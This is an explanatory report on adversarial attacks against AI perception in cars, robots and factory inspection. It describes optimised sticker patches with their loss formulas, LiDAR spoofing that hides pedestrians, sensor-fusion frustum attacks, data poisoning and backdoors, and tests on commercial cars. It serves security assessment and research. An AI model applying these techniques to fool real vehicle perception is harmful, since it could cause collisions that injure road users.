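# Assessing attacks and vulnerabilities of AI in vehicles, robots and factories

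## How do AI models act in cars, robots and factories, and what counts as an attack?

Cars, robots and factories increasingly rely on AI models to turn sensor readings into decisions. A model may recognise a road sign, guide a robot arm towards a cup, or pick out a cracked part on a conveyor belt. It learns its task from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Researchers showed in 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer, and the study of such attacks has since grown into a field called adversarial machine learning.

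When a model sorts photographs, an error only produces a wrong label, but the same error inside a machine can cause a collision, or have no effect because another part of the machine corrects it. A model-level result describes only the AI model's outputs, such as labelling a picture of a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". A system-level result describes what the whole machine physically does, such as a car driving through the junction without stopping.

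### From sensor to movement in three designs

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in automated driving and described a modular design as the industry's usual choice. In this design, separate programs run in a chain, each passing its results to the next. Suppose such a car nears a stop sign. The camera captures an image, and a perception model draws a box around the sign and labels it. A tracking program links the box to boxes from earlier images, so that the sign remains one object even if the model briefly misses it. A prediction program estimates where nearby cars and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A planning program then computes a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds that here ends at the stop line. A control program converts the trajectory into commands for the throttle, which regulates speed and spacing, the steering,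 which follows the curve of the path, and the brakes, which slow the car (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). The car moves closer as it slows, so the sign is larger in the next image. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, in which the machine's actions change what its sensors receive next.

Many cars combine data from several kinds of sensor, either before or after the perception step, and manufacturers differ widely in the sensors they use. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four LiDAR units (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system, against eight to eleven exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla. It also matters when the data are combined. A program can compare the sensors' results if each sensor produces its own list of objects, but if the software merges the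 raw data or intermediate features first, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared result before any comparison.

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one neural network, which maps camera images directly to a path or to steering and speed. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe an industry trend towards such designs in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, so the 2022 statement by Shen and colleagues that they served only for demonstrations is out of date. A similar type of model for robots, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", a VLA outputs a small movement of the gripper, a conventional controller drives the joint motors to carry it out, and the next camera image starts the cycle again. An end-to-end model does not have to produce an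 intermediate output such as "stop sign". Engineers therefore have fewer places to look for an error or insert a fixed rule, which is one reason Shen and colleagues found the modular design easier to debug.

Many AI models in factories alert operators but don't control machinery. For example, a model computes a defect score from a photo of a weld, and software turns on a lamp if the score exceeds a threshold. An operator then takes the part off the line. Other models monitor temperatures and pressures and raise an alarm when the pattern looks unusual. In both cases, a model's error has a physical effect only through what an operator does or fails to do. An attacker who wants to cause damage will often try to prevent the lamp or alarm from turning on, so that the operator carries on as normal. If the factory connects the same score directly to a valve or a reject arm, the operator no longer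 has to act on it, and the model becomes part of a control system, much like the perception model in a car.

### One missed stop sign, two explanations

Safety means that a machine poses no unreasonable risk of harm. Security means that it withstands people who try to make it fail, copy it or extract information from it. Robustness is narrower and applies to the model. A robust model's outputs stay correct when its inputs change, whether because of rain or an attacker. Safety and security can fail separately, as when someone steals a model without hurting anyone, or when a model endangers people by failing in bad weather.

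Low sun can make a car miss a stop sign. For *GLARE* (2022), Gray, Moraes and colleagues collected 2,157 dashcam images of US road signs in sun glare and ran several standard detectors on them. Their measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding a sign, naming it correctly and fitting a tight box around it. Detectors trained on images without glare averaged 19.4, while those trained on a mixture of conditions averaged 42.3. Glare may not be the only reason for the low scores. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, the glare in these images is mostly in the sky and not on the signs, and only one sign per image is labelled even when several are visible. A detector may therefore lose points for correctly finding a second sign.

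Reduced visibility also features in a current investigation of crashes that involved no attack, though the concern there is vehicles ahead rather than stop signs. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system FSD. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or airborne matter had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. In March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed stage, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

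An attacker can use stickers to cause the same missed sign on purpose. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers, shaped it to resemble graffiti and attached it to a real stop sign. Their classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This early result is model-level, because the classifier worked on cropped pictures of signs and its output did not control a vehicle.

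Ordinary conditions and attacks may cause the same wrong output, but past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. An engineer can estimate from driving records how often a car meets low sun at a junction, whereas an attacker chooses the junction and the hour, and repeats whatever worked. Sunlight can be involved in either case. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labelled it 80 km/h. Direct sunlight is a road condition, but aiming a mirror at the sign is an attack because a person deliberately changed something the model depends on. After a crash, investigators might struggle to tell one from the other, or a malicious sticker from ordinary vandalism.

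### What a threat model contains

To assess whether someone can attack a car, we first have to describe the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses similar dimensions and adds the stage of the model's life, since an attacker may act during training or after deployment.

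Attackers don't always want to cause a crash. Shen and colleagues found attacks meant to cause traffic violations, and others that faked an obstacle or a permanent red light so that the car would stop and block the road. Of the attacks they reviewed, 96.3% corrupted a model's outputs, and the rest were meant to obtain confidential information.

The main distinction in what attackers know is between a white-box attack, prepared with full access to the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and a black-box attack, prepared without them. Two thirds of the attacks in the review by Shen and colleagues were white-box. The rest did not require the parameters, although some still needed the model's confidence scores or details of the sensors. Few criminals will have the parameters of a commercial driving system, so white-box results can overstate the everyday danger. Vassilev and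 colleagues justify assuming full access as a way to test against the worst case.

Reach covers physical access to the scene or the sensors, remote access by radio or network, and privileged access to stored data and software. It limits what an attacker can change. In the complete threat model for the stop sign experiment, the attacker wants a particular false label and knows the classifier's parameters. The attacker can walk up to the sign but cannot access the car's computer, and can change the sign's surface but not the background behind it.

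### Four classes of attack

Most attacks on deployed models alter the input. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. If a model *f* correctly labels an image *x* as *y*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*. When the change is a printed or displayed pattern in front of a camera, it is called an adversarial patch. The stickers on the stop sign are an example.

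Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data to change what the model learns. For example, an employee of a labelling contractor could mark pictures of cracked castings as "good". An inspection model trained on those labels may then pass cracked castings, even if no one tampers with the camera or the factory afterwards.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Shen and colleagues cite an attack on an end-to-end driving model in which a roadside billboard displayed the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues classify most backdoors as poisoning because attackers usually plant them with poisoned data, though an attacker with access to the training code can also plant one. Testers may catch crude poisoning through poor results on ordinary test images, but a model with a backdoor can score well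 on every image that lacks the trigger.

Model theft, which the technical literature calls model extraction, means copying someone else's model. For example, a thief can buy a robot, record what its cameras capture and how it moves in response, and train a copy on those recordings. The theft does not move any machine by itself, but it costs the owner a trade secret and gives the thief a model to practice attacks on. A good copy makes it easier to prepare a transfer attack, which is developed on one model and used against another. Eykholt and colleagues partly justified their white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of a vehicle's model.

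Breaking into a car's network and sending a command directly to the brakes falls into none of these classes, because the command would work just as well if the car had no AI. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to conventional cybersecurity, but note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

### Why a machine differs from a program on a server

An attacker can interfere with a road vehicle's model by altering the vehicle's surroundings. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 63.0% altered objects in the surroundings and 27.8% interfered with a sensor directly, for instance with a laser. Only 11.1% required access to the vehicle's computers or to its development (a few attacks combined methods). Altering the surroundings is harder than attacking an online image service, because a sticker has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light,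 using colours that a printer can reproduce and a camera can register. Against an online service, an attacker can submit one altered picture after another and observe the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

A moving machine must also make decisions in time. At 108 km/h a car covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so a correct answer that comes late can be as harmful as a wrong one. Researchers have built inputs that slow a neural network down, but Shen and colleagues found no research up to 2021 on attacks that stop a driving system's AI from producing its output on time.

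The mass of these machines also matters. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so a two-tonne car at 108 km/h carries 900 kilojoules, four times as much as at half that speed. A company can withdraw a wrong answer on a website, but a car needs distance to brake and some injuries are permanent. A slow robot arm carries far less energy but can still crush a hand against a table.

These conditions vary between the three settings. The table gives typical cases, from which individual machines depart.

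| | Road vehicles | Robots | Factory models that advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can approach | Anyone on or beside the road | Staff, in a fenced cell; customers or residents, in a shop or home | Staff, contractors and suppliers; outsiders mostly through networks |
| How fast harm follows | Within seconds | Within a second if a person is in reach | Minutes for a missed alarm; weeks or months for a defective product |
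| Other checks | Other sensors, tracking, emergency braking, sometimes a driver | Limits on speed and force, fences, emergency stop | The operator, conventional alarms, separate shutdown systems, later inspections |
| How often models change | Every few weeks or months, by remote update | Irregularly, often with a new task | Seldom, often with a new product or camera |
| Safe state | Standing outside the flow of traffic | At rest and stable, with no one trapped | Manual inspection; for the process, a controlled shutdown or a stable holding condition |

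Frequent updates let a car manufacturer respond quickly to an attack, but they also make security test results go out of date sooner, because the tested model is replaced. AI models in factories are updated less often, so test results stay valid for longer, but unrepaired weaknesses also remain for longer.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk. A robot arm in a fenced cell is usually safe when it stands still, so designers can make it stop in response to almost any doubt about the model's output. For other machines, stopping can create danger. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle that other drivers do not expect. To be safe, it has to reach the hard shoulder or a place beyond the next exit, and it needs working perception to get there. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors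 correct its balance many times a second, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In a chemical reactor, a reaction that gives off heat continues after the pumps stop, and without cooling the temperature can rise until the vessel fails. Operators therefore shut down such a process in a fixed order, closing the feed while the cooling keeps running.

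If a machine stops whenever its model's output looks doubtful, an attacker can stop it by making the output look doubtful. A false stop on a factory floor mostly costs money, but on a motorway it may cause the kind of collision that stopping is meant to prevent. Designers therefore have to count false stops among the possible harms.

### What a vulnerability assessment adds to other tests

A vulnerability assessment is a structured search for ways a specified attacker could make a machine fail, with evidence of what happens when an attack succeeds. The typical measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack meets its stated goal. That goal may be to produce a false label or to keep a car from braking, so the rate means little unless the goal is reported with it.

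An accuracy test measures how often *f*(*x*) = *y* on images from ordinary use, whereas an assessment searches for any change allowed by the threat model that makes the output wrong. High accuracy gives little protection against such a search. In experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, a second classifier labelled 95.7% of its test images correctly, but stickers still fooled it in 87.5% of the frames from a passing car.

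In a conventional penetration test, specialists try to break into a system through weak passwords, open network ports or programming errors. A developer can often fix each flaw they report by correcting a line of code or changing a setting. The stop sign stickers instead exploit a weakness spread across the parameters the model learned in training, even though the software runs as its programmers intended. Retraining may reduce the weakness, but the usual evidence for improvement is that the attacks people have tried succeed less often. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography.

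Choosing which attacks to try takes judgement, since real attackers may not use the methods common in research papers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a web security study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the fraudsters had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. By the same reasoning, an assessment of a car's sign recognition should include signs altered with spray paint.

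## How can a vehicle's perception be fooled?

A computer search produced the graffiti-like stickers on the stop sign, and most later attacks on cameras use a similar search. Attacks on LiDAR can work differently, because an attacker can use a laser to falsify the distance measurements before any model processes them. More than 86% of the research that Shen and colleagues reviewed targeted perception. Of the perception research, 60% concerned cameras and 21.5% concerned LiDAR.

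### How an attacker computes a patch

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, becomes small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the colours of a patch, using a loss that becomes small when the model gives the output the attacker wants. A common form of the problem is:

minimise over *δ*: E*ₜ*[ *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*′) ] + *a* · *P*(*δ*) + *b* · *S*(*δ*)

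*δ* is the patch, *x* an image of the scene, *f* the model and *y*′ the output the attacker wants. The function *t* pastes the patch into the image and simulates one way a camera might see it, such as from further away, at an angle or in weaker light. E*ₜ* is the average over many such views. Without this average, the search tends to find a pattern that works in one photograph but fails once the car has moved a few metres. The printability term *P* measures how far each colour in the patch is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. The smoothness term *S* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because fine detail blurs at a distance. The weights *a* and *b* set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for a patch that survives printing and photography.

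The computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many times. This calculation is only possible in a white-box attack. Otherwise the attacker can prepare the patch on a similar model, or try changes and observe the outputs.

The loss *L* depends on the goal. To hide an object, *L* can be the detector's confidence that the object is there. To create a false sign, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the squared shortfall max(0, *T* − *c*)² in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, where *c* is the detector's confidence in the false sign and *T* is the threshold for accepting a detection. With a threshold of 0.5, a confidence of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.09, and any confidence above 0.5 gives zero, so views in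 which the attack already works no longer influence the search.

The attacker also has to choose where the patch goes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a balance between a patch's content, shape, size and position, and notes that patches optimised for strength inevitably become conspicuous. Some attackers use an ordinary sticker and search only for the best position and rotation.

### From sign classifiers to detectors

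Stickers change the light that a sign's surface reflects. A person still recognises the sign by its word and outline, but a model has learned whatever combinations of edges and colours separated the classes in its training images. The attacker's search finds marks that make these combinations more like those of another class.

Eykholt and colleagues computed their pattern using photographs of stop signs taken in various conditions, so that it would work from more than one viewpoint. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, they made one version as a full-size printed poster that covered the sign and another that confined the changes to a few stickers. No standard test existed, so they proposed testing with laboratory photographs and then with video from a moving car. The stickers worked less often in the video.

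Unlike their classifier, a detector has to find signs in a whole road scene. It evaluates many overlapping boxes of different sizes, so an attack on a sign has to affect every box that could produce a correct detection. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites an experiment by Lu and others in which these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. A 2017 paper concluded that adversarial examples were no cause for worry in the object detectors of autonomous vehicles, but Shen and colleagues point to two 2018 papers in which attacks fooled camera-based detectors in physical tests. Gupta and Passerone describe ShapeShifter, an attack on a detector whose creators averaged over simulated views, as in the formula above. The detector consistently labelled their altered stop signs as other objects.

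Later attackers also changed the lighting. Gupta and Passerone report attacks that use shadows, reflective patches that alter a sign's appearance only in a car's headlights, and LEDs. Because many cameras record an image line by line, the LEDs produce stripes in the image that people at the roadside do not see. An inspector who looks at the sign by day could miss both the patches and the LED attack.

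### Hiding objects and inventing them

The same search can hide a car or a pedestrian. In experiments that Gupta and Passerone summarise, a printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3, an older detector. In the experiments they summarise, a pattern resembling a QR code also hid pedestrians from infrared detectors by changing the infrared radiation that reached the camera.

Attackers can also make a vehicle detect objects that aren't there. An electronic display beside the road can show a pedestrian or a false speed limit. In an attack called AdvRoad, a poster that blended into the road surface made camera-based detectors report a nonexistent obstacle. A single camera does not measure distance, so a model has to infer depth from cues that a flat picture can also supply, such as an object's size and its position on the road.

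All these attackers have to alter something in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes an attack that instead puts a sticker with faint dots on the camera, which changes the light arriving from every object at once. The attacker does not have to touch the objects being misread, but would have to reach the car.

### Lane markings and object tracks

A lane-centring system detects the lane lines, computes the middle of the lane from them and steers the car towards it. In 2021, Takami Sato and others attacked such systems with a pattern on the road surface that imitated dirt and ordinary wear. According to Gupta and Passerone, the pattern shifted the detected lane to the left, so the car steered left. The attacker again changes reflected light, this time from the road. Real lane lines are often worn or partly covered, so a useful model has to recognise faint and broken marks, which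 means it can also mistake false marks for lane lines.

This attack was meant to change the car's path, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had sought a false label. This makes the search for a pattern harder because, once the car begins to drift, its camera films the road from a position not found in any recording of normal driving. The attacker therefore has to compute the pattern for the path the car will take under attack. Systems of this kind also require a driver who watches the road and can correct the steering.

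Tracking can compensate for a detector's brief errors, but Shen and colleagues note that attacks on tracking can lead to a collision if the car misjudges the path of the vehicle ahead. A tracker estimates an object's speed from its recent positions. Suppose a patch shifts the box around the car ahead a further 20 cm to the side in each of several images taken a tenth of a second apart. The tracker will compute a sideways speed of two metres per second and may then predict that the car is leaving the lane, even after the detector places the box correctly again.

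### Falsifying LiDAR distances

A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and measures the time *t* until the reflection returns. The distance to the object is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, and many such measurements form a cloud of points. An attacker who aims a stronger laser at the sensor can overwrite the real reflections. An injection attack adds points where there is no object, while a removal attack erases the points of a real object.

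Until recently researchers had shown this only at short range and at speeds of 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested it on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 paper for the NDSS security conference. They placed their device beside a private road and tried to hide a pedestrian standing 10 metres from it. Their equipment automatically found and tracked the car's sensor from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car, and the researchers ran detection software on the LiDAR data.

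The tests covered one sensor without pulse fingerprinting and one with it. Fingerprinting lets a LiDAR recognise its own pulses, and manufacturers introduced it to prevent interference between sensors. The table gives the attack success rates at 60 km/h and how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack success | No fingerprinting: detection without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detection without attack |
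|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The results for the first sensor are serious because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian only appears at that distance, the car has almost no room left to stop. The results for the second sensor are harder to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 metres even without an attack. A 50% success rate is therefore little evidence of the laser's effect.

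Sato and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests, in which driving software controlled a small test vehicle. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it hit the car at no more than 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The study includes a removal attack at 60 km/h, but no collision at high speed. The detection software in the closed-loop tests grouped nearby points by simple geometry, without a neural network. It failed because the points were missing, and retraining a model would not restore them.

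The injection attack worked only on an older sensor with a predictable scanning pattern. Newer sensors vary their timing, which defeats it. The researchers also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, and their device tracked one LiDAR at a time. They informed several manufacturers before publication and acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also studied how to detect such attacks.

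A false point cloud can also mislead a machine about its position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching the current LiDAR scan to earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable this matching is to spoofing, which an attacker could use to choose where to attack. The paper also demonstrates the attack on a robot during a long drive.

### When cameras and LiDAR are combined

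Combining sensors helps most when an attack affects only one of them. If a laser erases a car from the LiDAR point cloud, the camera may still show it. But an attacker can exploit differences in what the two sensors measure. A camera shows an object's direction precisely but its distance poorly, so a box around the object in the image corresponds to a long, widening region of space in front of the lens. In the frustum attack, named after the shape of that region, the attacker adds false LiDAR points inside it. The points match the direction of a real car in the image but put it at the wrong distance, so the attack can pass a check for agreement between the sensors. Gupta and Passerone report that the researchers tested this attack on three LiDAR-only designs and on five models that combined camera and LiDAR data in three different ways.

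A solid object can affect the camera and the LiDAR at once, because its shape changes both the picture and the laser reflections. Gupta and Passerone list a 2021 study in which researchers used 3D-printed objects to attack perception systems that combine sensors. Sato and colleagues conclude that combining sensors generally improves robustness but is far from a sufficient defence. They add that a second LiDAR may help less than expected, because manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping scan areas to prevent interference.

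### Sign attacks made with image generators

Many optimised patches look like coloured noise, which can make people suspicious. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a detector labels as a traffic sign. Such a picture could appear on a billboard or the back of a van, so the attacker does not have to touch a real sign.

The generator starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image that fits a written description. Ma and colleagues changed the starting noise and the numerical encoding of an empty text prompt that helps steer the generator, rather than individual pixels. They minimised *L*ₛ + *λL*_d, where *L*_d is the squared shortfall described earlier, *L*ₛ measures how poorly the picture matches the attacker's description, and *λ* sets their relative weight. The description leaves out giveaways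 such as the word "STOP". In simulated tests, removing *L*_d reduced the success rate for stop signs to 0.9%. Removing *L*ₛ hardly affected the success rate, but the word "STOP" often reappeared.

The method exploits a difference between people and detectors. When the researchers left the word out of the description, only 19% of human answers identified the result as a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of cases. Leaving out the usual shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%, which suggests the detector depends more on shape than on text.

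For the outdoor tests, the researchers printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of video frames overall. They also tested two production cars, whose displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs. The pictures were "natural-looking" only in comparison with those from most older methods. Of 121 people asked, 21% took the picture for a real stop sign, but only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. Older methods scored between 12% and 18% on the second question, except for one version that kept the word "STOP", which most people recognised as a sign.

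### One pattern for a whole video

An end-to-end model outputs steering and speed, so an attack can target them directly. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) searched for a single faint pattern that shifts both when added to every frame of a video. For each control they used the loss (1/*β*) · exp(−*d*Δ/*β*), where Δ is the change in the model's output, *d* is +1 or −1 depending on the desired direction, and *β* sets how steeply the loss falls. They summed the loss over both controls and all frames, and limited how much any pixel could change.

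If one control responds more easily, it can dominate the search. UniAda therefore adjusts the weights during the search, giving more to the control that lags behind. Compared with equal weights, this raised the average speed error on real videos from 1.1 to 11.0 km/h and the steering error from 3.1° to 3.5°. Errors were much larger on two models trained on simulated driving, averaging 29.2° and 25.6° for steering and about 20 km/h for speed. The model used for the real videos also received images of motion between frames, which the attack left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its smaller errors.

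These experiments do not show that one "universal" pattern works on a different road, because the researchers computed a separate pattern for each of 14 recordings, none longer than 66 frames, and tested it on the same recording. The attack was also white-box, and the pattern covered the whole image, so an attacker would need access to the camera's data or a way to reproduce the pattern at the lens. No car responded to the false steering commands, so every frame came from the original drive.

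In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers that perception passes to later stages, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Shen and colleagues had found no attacks on prediction or planning up to 2021. On a test car, the altered numbers moved the end of the planned path by up to about 8 metres, although the models did not control the car. An attacker would first have to get into the software or find a physical way to cause exactly those errors.

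### Why attacks weaken outside the laboratory

A camera records less detail of an object as it gets farther away. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a 60 cm poster is 60 pixels wide at 10 metres and 20 at 30 metres, while a 10 cm sticker shrinks from ten pixels to about three. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the false stop sign fooled one older detector, YOLOv4, in every frame up to 10 metres but in 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Viewing the poster from the side also makes it look narrower, and the attacker cannot predict every angle from which a car will approach.

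Light matters just as much for some signs. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The false speed limit sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions, so darkness alone does not make a camera attack fail.

The camera then adjusts the exposure, reduces noise, sharpens edges and may compress the picture before the model receives it. The attacker seldom knows the exact steps. Ma and colleagues found that strong compression, blurring or added noise stopped some but not all of their attacks.

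Attackers' greatest obstacle is often not knowing the model they are attacking. An older pixel-based attack called SIB succeeded in 98.6% of simulated cases against the detector it was optimised for, but in no more than 20.4% against seven others. The pictures from the image generator transferred far better, succeeding in an average of 82.7% of cases across the same eight detectors. Results also depend heavily on the test conditions. The generated stop sign fooled one of the eight, DETR, in 42% of simulated cases but in 99% of frames filmed outdoors, straight ahead on a sunny day. Ma and colleagues say it is still poorly understood why the generated pictures transfer so well.

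## When does a fooled model make a vehicle act unsafely?

Researchers measured most of the camera attacks described so far by the share of video frames in which a model gave a wrong output. A car can drive safely through many such frames, so these rates do not measure how often it would run a stop sign or hit someone. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attacker has to cross. One, the system-to-AI gap, lies between what an attacker can physically do, such as attaching stickers or aiming a laser, and the change in pixels or LiDAR points that would fool the model. An attacker can cross this gap with printed patches, but the whole-video pattern by Zhang and colleagues exists only digitally.

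A model's error may not change how the vehicle behaves, a problem called the AI-to-system gap. The error may concern an object that is still too far away to matter, or a later program may correct it. Up to 2021, few researchers tested whether model errors affected the vehicle's behaviour. Of the attack and defence evaluations that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 25.4% included such a system-level test, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection. In the reviews they used for comparison, all of the attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition included one. Cost may explain part of the difference, since they cite a price of about $250,000 for one automated test vehicle.

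### How close the error has to come

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *v* · *t*ᵣ + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, about 20 metres in all. If an attack hides a stationary obstacle only beyond that distance, the software can still detect the obstacle and stop the car in time. If the attack keeps working until the car is 12 metres away, the car hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h.

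The deciding distance depends on the car's speed and how hard the software brakes. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the same car needs about 33 metres to stop. An attack that works only at long range may therefore fail against a car that brakes hard but succeed against one that brakes gently for comfort.

### One detection can outlast many misses

An attack can also fail because the software keeps objects in memory. A typical tracker starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and deletes it only after a run of misses, and a single detection restarts the count. Suppose the tracker deletes an object after 40 consecutive misses and the camera records 20 frames a second. Deletion then takes two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. If an attack fools the detector in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the object in a given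 run of 40 frames is only 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against a detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

They also ran three stop sign attacks in a driving simulator, with software that covered every step from detection to control. The attacks were ShapeShifter, SIB and RP₂, which is a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers designed for detectors. The car approached the sign at five speeds between 16 and 48 km/h, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. RP₂ and SIB never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter fooled the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it caused violations only at 16 km/h, when the slow approach allowed enough consecutive missed detections for the tracker to delete the sign.

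Simulated cameras may differ from real ones, so Shen and colleagues compared detections of the ShapeShifter sign in 20 real drives with those in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the simulated detections, but it does not show whether the simulated car brakes like a real one.

### Thirty attempts on four commercial cars

Carmakers do not publish their sign recognition software, so outsiders have to test the finished car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, under an agreement with the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed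 limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

The researchers tried to hide signs with three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE (2022). They prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and used the patches as transfer attacks on the five functions, for 30 combinations in total. Because no one had published code for these attacks, the researchers rebuilt them. On the original models, their versions of RP₂ and FTE performed about as well as the original papers reported, and their version of SIB performed better.

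A person drove each car past the sign at 8 km/h, three times per combination, on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign before the car passed it. For a speed limit sign, the attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the limit as the car passed.

Without patches, the cars displayed the correct sign in every run. With patches, the attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. One was RP₂, for which the original paper had reported a transfer rate of 18.9%, so this car's stop sign function was easier to fool than the academic models. FTE never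 worked, although its original paper had reported a transfer rate of 89.8% and a success against an unnamed production car.

These results are the best evidence here on commercial cars, but they measure only what a dashboard displayed. No car had to brake automatically for a sign, and a driver could have seen the sign directly. With three runs per combination, the confidence intervals are also wide. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all sales of the five candidate brands, which assumes that every model from a brand used the same software as the one tested, so "at least" is hard to justify.

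The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 km/h but 4.5 seconds at 40 km/h, so the cameras in these tests had about five times as long to detect it.

### Signs that stay in memory

Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs for longer. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, and drove past its former position 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run and cleared it only after passing that position. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, did not retain signs after they were removed.

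This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work throughout the car's approach. The researchers think it may be a major reason for the low success rate. It cannot be the only reason, because the car without the memory resisted every attack, while the car that twice failed to display a stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' models must also matter, but outsiders cannot examine them.

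### Converting frame rates into sign rates

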